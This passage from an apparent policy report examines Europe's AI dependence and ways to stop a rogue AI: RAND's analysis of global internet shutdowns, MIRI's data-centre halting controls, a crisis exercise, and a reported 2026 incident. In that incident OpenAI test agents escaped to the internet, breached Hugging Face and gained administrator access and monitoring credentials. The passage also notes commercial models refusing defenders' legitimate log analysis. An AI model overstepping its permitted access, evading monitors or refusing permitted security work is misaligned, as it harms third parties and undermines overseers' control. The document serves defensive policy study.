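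European researchers disagreed about what to do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't build models to compete with Mythos or Fable. He would have Europe secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments, and back them with credible threats over trade.

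Röttger is probably right about the next few years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Mistral, the leading European developer, has fallen far behind since 2024, and that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity for a rival to do better. But a contract wouldn't have kept Fable 5 online in June, because Anthropic wanted to serve its European customers but could not lawfully do so. The threat over trade is the useful part of Röttger's proposal, because it is aimed at the government that issues the orders.

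British MPs had raised the same worry in February. Charlie Maynard told Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, that he was concerned about how deeply American companies were embedded in Britain's defence and government systems. Milward replied that "the infrastructure we build in the UK is not on wheels", according to the transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). The buildings do stay in Britain, but that doesn't answer the worry, because Khan lost his email without anyone moving a data centre. Milward also said that Microsoft's cloud gave customers access to about 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 were available from within Britain.

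### What Europe has replaced

European efforts to reduce dependence on American technology have gone furthest with ordinary office software. By October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved about 40,000 email accounts from Microsoft to open-source programs. Projects like this take years of planning, but they show that a government can do without Microsoft's email.

European banks launched Wero, a system for sending money directly between bank accounts, in 2024. It has tens of millions of users, but people still use it mostly to pay each other. The European Central Bank doesn't expect to issue a digital euro before 2029.

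Europe has achieved much less in cloud hosting. Local providers have stopped losing market share but have not regained any since 2022. Many European companies don't want to switch. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that in May 2026 the French defence company Thales agreed with Google to provide a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and that Telefónica signed a similar agreement for Spain. Arrangements like these can keep data under European control and let local staff run the service, but they still depend on Google's software. If Google had to stop sending updates, the cloud would keep working for a while but become steadily less secure.

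Mistral was reportedly raising €3 billion in June, at a valuation of €20 billion. The money would help it build more of its own data centres, but they would run on Nvidia's chips. Europe could therefore protect itself from a sudden shutdown of a hosted model well before it could do without American suppliers.

### What an American order can't reach

China is much less exposed than Europe. A Chinese developer can host its model with Alibaba, distribute its app through Huawei and take payment through WeChat, so an American order to suppliers would mainly deprive it of foreign customers. It would also lose some foreign computing power, because Chinese developers have been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

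Chips are the weakest layer of China's AI infrastructure, and American policy on them has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. The department also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that allegedly helped supply China with restricted chips.

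Blacklisting a company stops it from lawfully buying more American chips, but the chips it already has keep working. They wouldn't wear out quickly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of the chips in a year at that rate, but engineers can return many faulty chips to service. A data centre with a stockpile could therefore run for years without buying more, although it would fall behind competitors that could buy newer chips. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, which helps detect smuggling but doesn't let anyone turn the chips off.

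Open-weight models are a more basic limit, because people who have downloaded one need no further service from its developer. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main website for sharing weights, and a court could order it to remove a model. But Alibaba runs a similar site in China, and anyone who already has a copy can pass it on.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to eight months. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight.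 Epoch's three-month average is shorter partly because it includes American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama.

If open-weight models trail closed ones by three to eight months, banning a new closed model would keep its abilities out of general circulation for about that long. This could still be worth doing, because in a case like Mythos 5, defenders could use the time to repair the software that the model can break into. But the ban would achieve less each month, and once a comparable open-weight model appeared, it would mostly punish the company that had obeyed.

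These estimates predate the models that the June order covered, and they average over many tests, so the gap in a dangerous skill such as hacking could be longer or shorter. Open-weight developers may also tune their models for well-known tests, which would make the gap look shorter than it is.

The gap could also change in response to a ban. If Chinese developers have gained as much from training on Claude's answers as Anthropic believes, switching off the leading closed models would also slow the development of open ones. Developers could stop publishing their models' weights, which would make future models easier to control. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns Europe not to count on companies continuing to release them.

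## Studies of a global internet shutdown against a rogue AI

The cutoffs described so far would target a known company or country, but officials would have no such target if a rogue AI had copies on computers around the world. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, therefore asks whether the United States could shut down the whole internet. In his November 2025 paper, he examines three ways of doing this and doubts that any would work reliably.

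### What the RAND study assumes

Vermeer considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The AI in his extreme scenario can affect physical systems as well as computers, and can survive without people to maintain it.

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to more machines and from coordinating its existing copies, but it wouldn't delete those copies.

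A rogue AI would need far more traffic to copy itself than to coordinate with its copies. A one-terabyte file of weights takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for a data centre. It takes about nine days at 10 megabits a second and about three months at 1 megabit a second. An instruction to another copy might be only a few thousand bytes, which even the slowest of these links can carry in a fraction of a second. A shutdown that removed most of the internet's capacity could therefore greatly slow the AI's spread but barely affect its coordination.

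| Method | Who would have to act | What would keep working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw backbone routes | Nearly all the largest international carriers | Direct links between other networks; private networks |
| Disable the root servers | All 12 operators, nine of them American | Connections to known addresses; stored lookups for about a day |
| Disconnect exchange points and cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links, links within countries, satellites |

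### Withdrawing backbone routes

The largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, can reach the whole internet by exchanging traffic with each other for free. Vermeer thinks that if they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Nobody publishes an official list of them. Monitoring systems would also detect the withdrawals and might automatically reverse them. If only the American carriers took part, they might isolate the United States while copies of the AI kept running on both sides of the border.

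Even if every large carrier cooperated, the phrase "nearly the entire internet" looks too strong. Cloud and video companies connect directly to many household internet providers, so much of their traffic never crosses a Tier 1 network. Vermeer himself notes that the biggest content companies have private links and their own undersea cables. Two copies of an AI in one cloud company's data centres in Ohio and Ireland might keep communicating over that company's own network. Vermeer's most doubtful assumption is that a capable AI couldn't set up fast new routes through smaller networks, though it might not need new routes when so many private links already exist.

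He adds that a complete shutdown would probably require all of the roughly 200,000 autonomous systems to withdraw their routes. That number is probably too high, since public routing tables showed fewer than 80,000 in 2025, but a complete shutdown would be hardly more practical with the lower number.

Vermeer also considers acting through the five regional registries, which certify who holds which internet addresses. This would depend on a strict form of route checking that few networks use. He cites a 2022 survey of networks that had joined a routing-security scheme, in which only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version of it.

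### Disabling the root servers

Vermeer thinks shutting down the DNS root servers may be easier, because most of the operators are American and the rest are in allied countries. All 12 operators would have to act at almost the same time, and the change would have to reach all their machines.

Stored lookups would keep domain names working for a while, and some network administrators have their own copies of the root zone. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day.

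By then the shutdown might be hurting people more than the AI. As Vermeer puts it, "DNS is a solution to a human problem". If a hospital keeps its patient records with a cloud company, a nurse's computer has to look up the company's domain name to open them, and that lookup would fail. A copy of the AI that has saved the addresses of other copies could still contact them.

A root-server shutdown would work best against agents that depend on a model hosted on its developer's servers, because losing the DNS would do them more harm. But the developer could stop those agents by refusing their requests, which would leave everyone else's internet working.

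### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Physical disconnection would prevent an AI from finding new routes through equipment that still works. But Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful. He cites counts of 1,000 to 1,500 active internet exchange points and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables.

A few exchanges, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of internet traffic. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. Vermeer estimates that closing the top 10 to 20 exchanges and disabling important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic.

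He supports this partly with a doubtful 2016 estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Someone in Germany who watches a video stored in Frankfurt, for example, has no reason to send traffic through Virginia.

Disconnecting the main exchanges and cables would make it much slower to copy a large model across an ocean. Copying between data centres on the same continent could continue over private links, and satellites could carry messages between continents. Vermeer concludes that even losing every exchange point would probably slow global traffic but not stop it.

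### The harm, and what Vermeer concludes

A global shutdown would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control, military communications and the systems that run power and water plants. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if nobody has prepared for the shutdown, but doesn't estimate the cost. The Egyptian and Iranian shutdowns are a poor guide to the harm, because foreign banks, suppliers and cloud companies kept working.

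During a shutdown, the people trying to remove the AI would have to find infected machines, share evidence and send repairs without the internet, while the AI might still have some of its connections. The shutdown could give them time, but only if they could work faster than the AI while offline.

Vermeer also considers detonating nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses could damage electronics on the ground, and releasing AI tools to compete with the rogue AI or hunt it down. He thinks the pulses could cause enormous damage and provoke nuclear retaliation. He considers the AI tools more promising but speculative, and thinks they might also escape control.

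Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools probably couldn't reliably stop an AI that had already spread around the world. Vermeer also argues that governments should plan with each other and with companies before a crisis, because acting alone at the last minute is unlikely to be enough, and that preventing such a crisis is especially important if nobody has an effective response to one.

The evidence supports Vermeer's doubts about unilateral action. The paper is a preliminary analysis with no experiments or probabilities, but its main premise, that no single government controls the world's internet routes, is well established. The paper is less informative about how much a partial shutdown would slow an AI, because that depends on the AI's abilities, which Vermeer has to assume.

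### The local measures he excluded

Vermeer leaves out cutting power to data centres and isolating parts of a network because these measures are local. He says they are probably critical to an overall strategy, and that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region might be better than an electromagnetic pulse where authorities can identify specific targets.

His objections to a global shutdown mostly don't apply to these measures. Unlike the internet, with its many routes, a data centre has a limited number of outside connections, and they all enter a building that somebody controls. Switching off the servers also stops the AI from computing, which disconnecting them doesn't do. The damage falls mainly on that data centre's customers, and officials don't need the agreement of carriers on several continents.

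Local measures are also difficult. Cutting the electricity supply wouldn't stop most large data centres immediately, because they have batteries and diesel generators, often with a day or more of fuel. The operator, or officials who enter the building, would have to switch off the machines. A government could order this at home but would need help abroad.

The greatest difficulty is finding the AI. If investigators find only nine of the ten data centres running copies, the AI can spread again from the tenth. A global internet shutdown has one clear advantage over a local measure, which is that nobody needs to know where the copies are. But it would leave all ten data centres running, so somebody would still have to find them.

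### Stopping AI at the data centre

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, examine these controls in more detail. They work at MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty to halt advanced AI development. They think computing hardware is the best place to intervene, because large models need many specialised chips. They grade each measure's readiness in 2025 as "high", meaning there is no technological obstacle, "medium", meaning it needs significant work, or "low", meaning it lacks even a working prototype or important parts of it are still undefined.

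| Measure | Readiness |
| --- | --- |
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Monitoring or restricting computing at the data centre | High |
| Gathering AI chips into registered data centres | Medium |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Locating or restricting chips through features built into them | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

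The grades are the researchers' preliminary estimates and cover only the technology. Inspections may be graded "high" for readiness, but inspectors still need a legal right to enter the building. Nvidia's recent location checks suggest that chip tracking may have advanced since 2025.

In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues write that authorities facing a rogue AI would need to find the hardware it was running on, for example by tracing its internet address, and shut that hardware off. To slow its spread, cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers were real people. Power grids and stock markets would need safeguards to keep one failure from causing others.

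They consider a shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is running only in data centres. If it has spread to personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, they say finding it could be "effectively impossible", and they don't know whether a shutdown is technically feasible. Their suggestions for further research on that case include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons, so they are nearly as pessimistic as Vermeer about the worst case.

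Copies of a rogue AI are harder to find if the model is small. A model with a trillion weights would probably need servers that are fairly easy to count, but copies of a dangerous model small enough for a gaming computer could be spread across millions of homes. If researchers keep getting the same abilities from smaller models, data-centre controls will gradually catch fewer of the dangerous ones.

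These controls also have to be in place before an emergency, because officials can't find a rogue AI's servers quickly if they don't know where the large clusters are or whom to call. Barnett and colleagues therefore want governments to start tracking AI hardware soon. MIRI's draft treaty includes such tracking, but a government could keep a register of data centres and emergency contacts without accepting the treaty's ban on training.

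### Rehearsing a crisis

Officials might also disagree about what to shut down, or not realise that they were dealing with an AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) studied this by running the same "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Vermeer was one of the RAND researchers involved, so the exercises are not independent of his paper.

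The four groups had 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former government officials and the other 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to decide what was happening and recommend a response.

At the start, a cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when intelligence showed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. They were spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

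Participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly ask China for that help while mobilising against it, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first week could ruin the next week's response.

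Whoever was responsible, participants wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is one of the local measures that Vermeer's paper leaves out.

Participants in all four sessions doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown of machines such as robots and vehicles. They wanted to know which systems were most dangerous and which companies could turn them off. They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, but had little beyond the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the robots might be foreign-made, so the government would need help from companies abroad. Some participants thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines,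 in case an attacker had taken over the software. Two groups also discussed the risks to security and civil rights of putting such switches in so many products.

An exercise like this can show what information officials would ask for, which decisions conflict and which plans are missing, but not whether a particular shutdown would work, because participants don't carry one out. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but the organisers had written a scenario in which the AI had already spread worldwide. Smith and colleagues say they would need a large enough number of sessions to judge which policies are best.

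### The Hugging Face breach

A real but much smaller case occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. Agents using the models got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

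| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to suspicious agents in a test; they let the test continue |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
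| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and starts to contain them |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work using the internal model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI has found and shut down one more version |

Hugging Face detected the attack within a few days, and OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began, close to the one week allowed in the RAND exercise. But OpenAI could have known much sooner, since Axios reports that an internal team had noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access about a month before the June alert. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

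The attribution also involved some luck. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI said that further evidence from Hugging Face's investigation supported this. If the agents had belonged to a developer that kept quiet or never noticed, attribution could have taken far longer.

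Hugging Face acted before it knew who was responsible. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had fixed the weakness the agents used to get in, removed the agents from the affected systems, rebuilt the compromised machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. The exercise participants wanted local defences of this kind regardless of who was attacking.

OpenAI then stopped the hacking tests, removed administrator accounts that the agents had created, and at first blocked all outgoing network access from its research workloads. This was a small network cutoff that the owner of the machines could impose without asking any outside carrier. OpenAI also shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away those models' weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

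Neither company credits an internet provider, domain registry or exchange point with containing the agents. A global internet shutdown on 20 July would have come a week after the break-in ended. It would also have made it harder for the two companies to compare evidence, which was how they found the connection.

Defenders needed AI too. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. Hugging Face says such work would usually take days. When a security team most needs AI, a network shutdown could cut off its access to a hosted model.

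The case is good evidence for stopping agents at the data centre when their developer controls the machines running the model. It is weaker evidence about an agent that has copied its own weights elsewhere or is trying to avoid shutdown. OpenAI concluded, with help from outside reviewers, that its agents were trying to complete their tests.

Even so, the agents had gained access that could have made them harder to stop. On 19 July they broke into some of OpenAI's systems, gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure, and could read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios. An agent trying to keep running might have used such access to hide from the staff looking for it. OpenAI also did not find the last version of the model family until 29 July, even though it was looking for its own software on computers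 it controlled.
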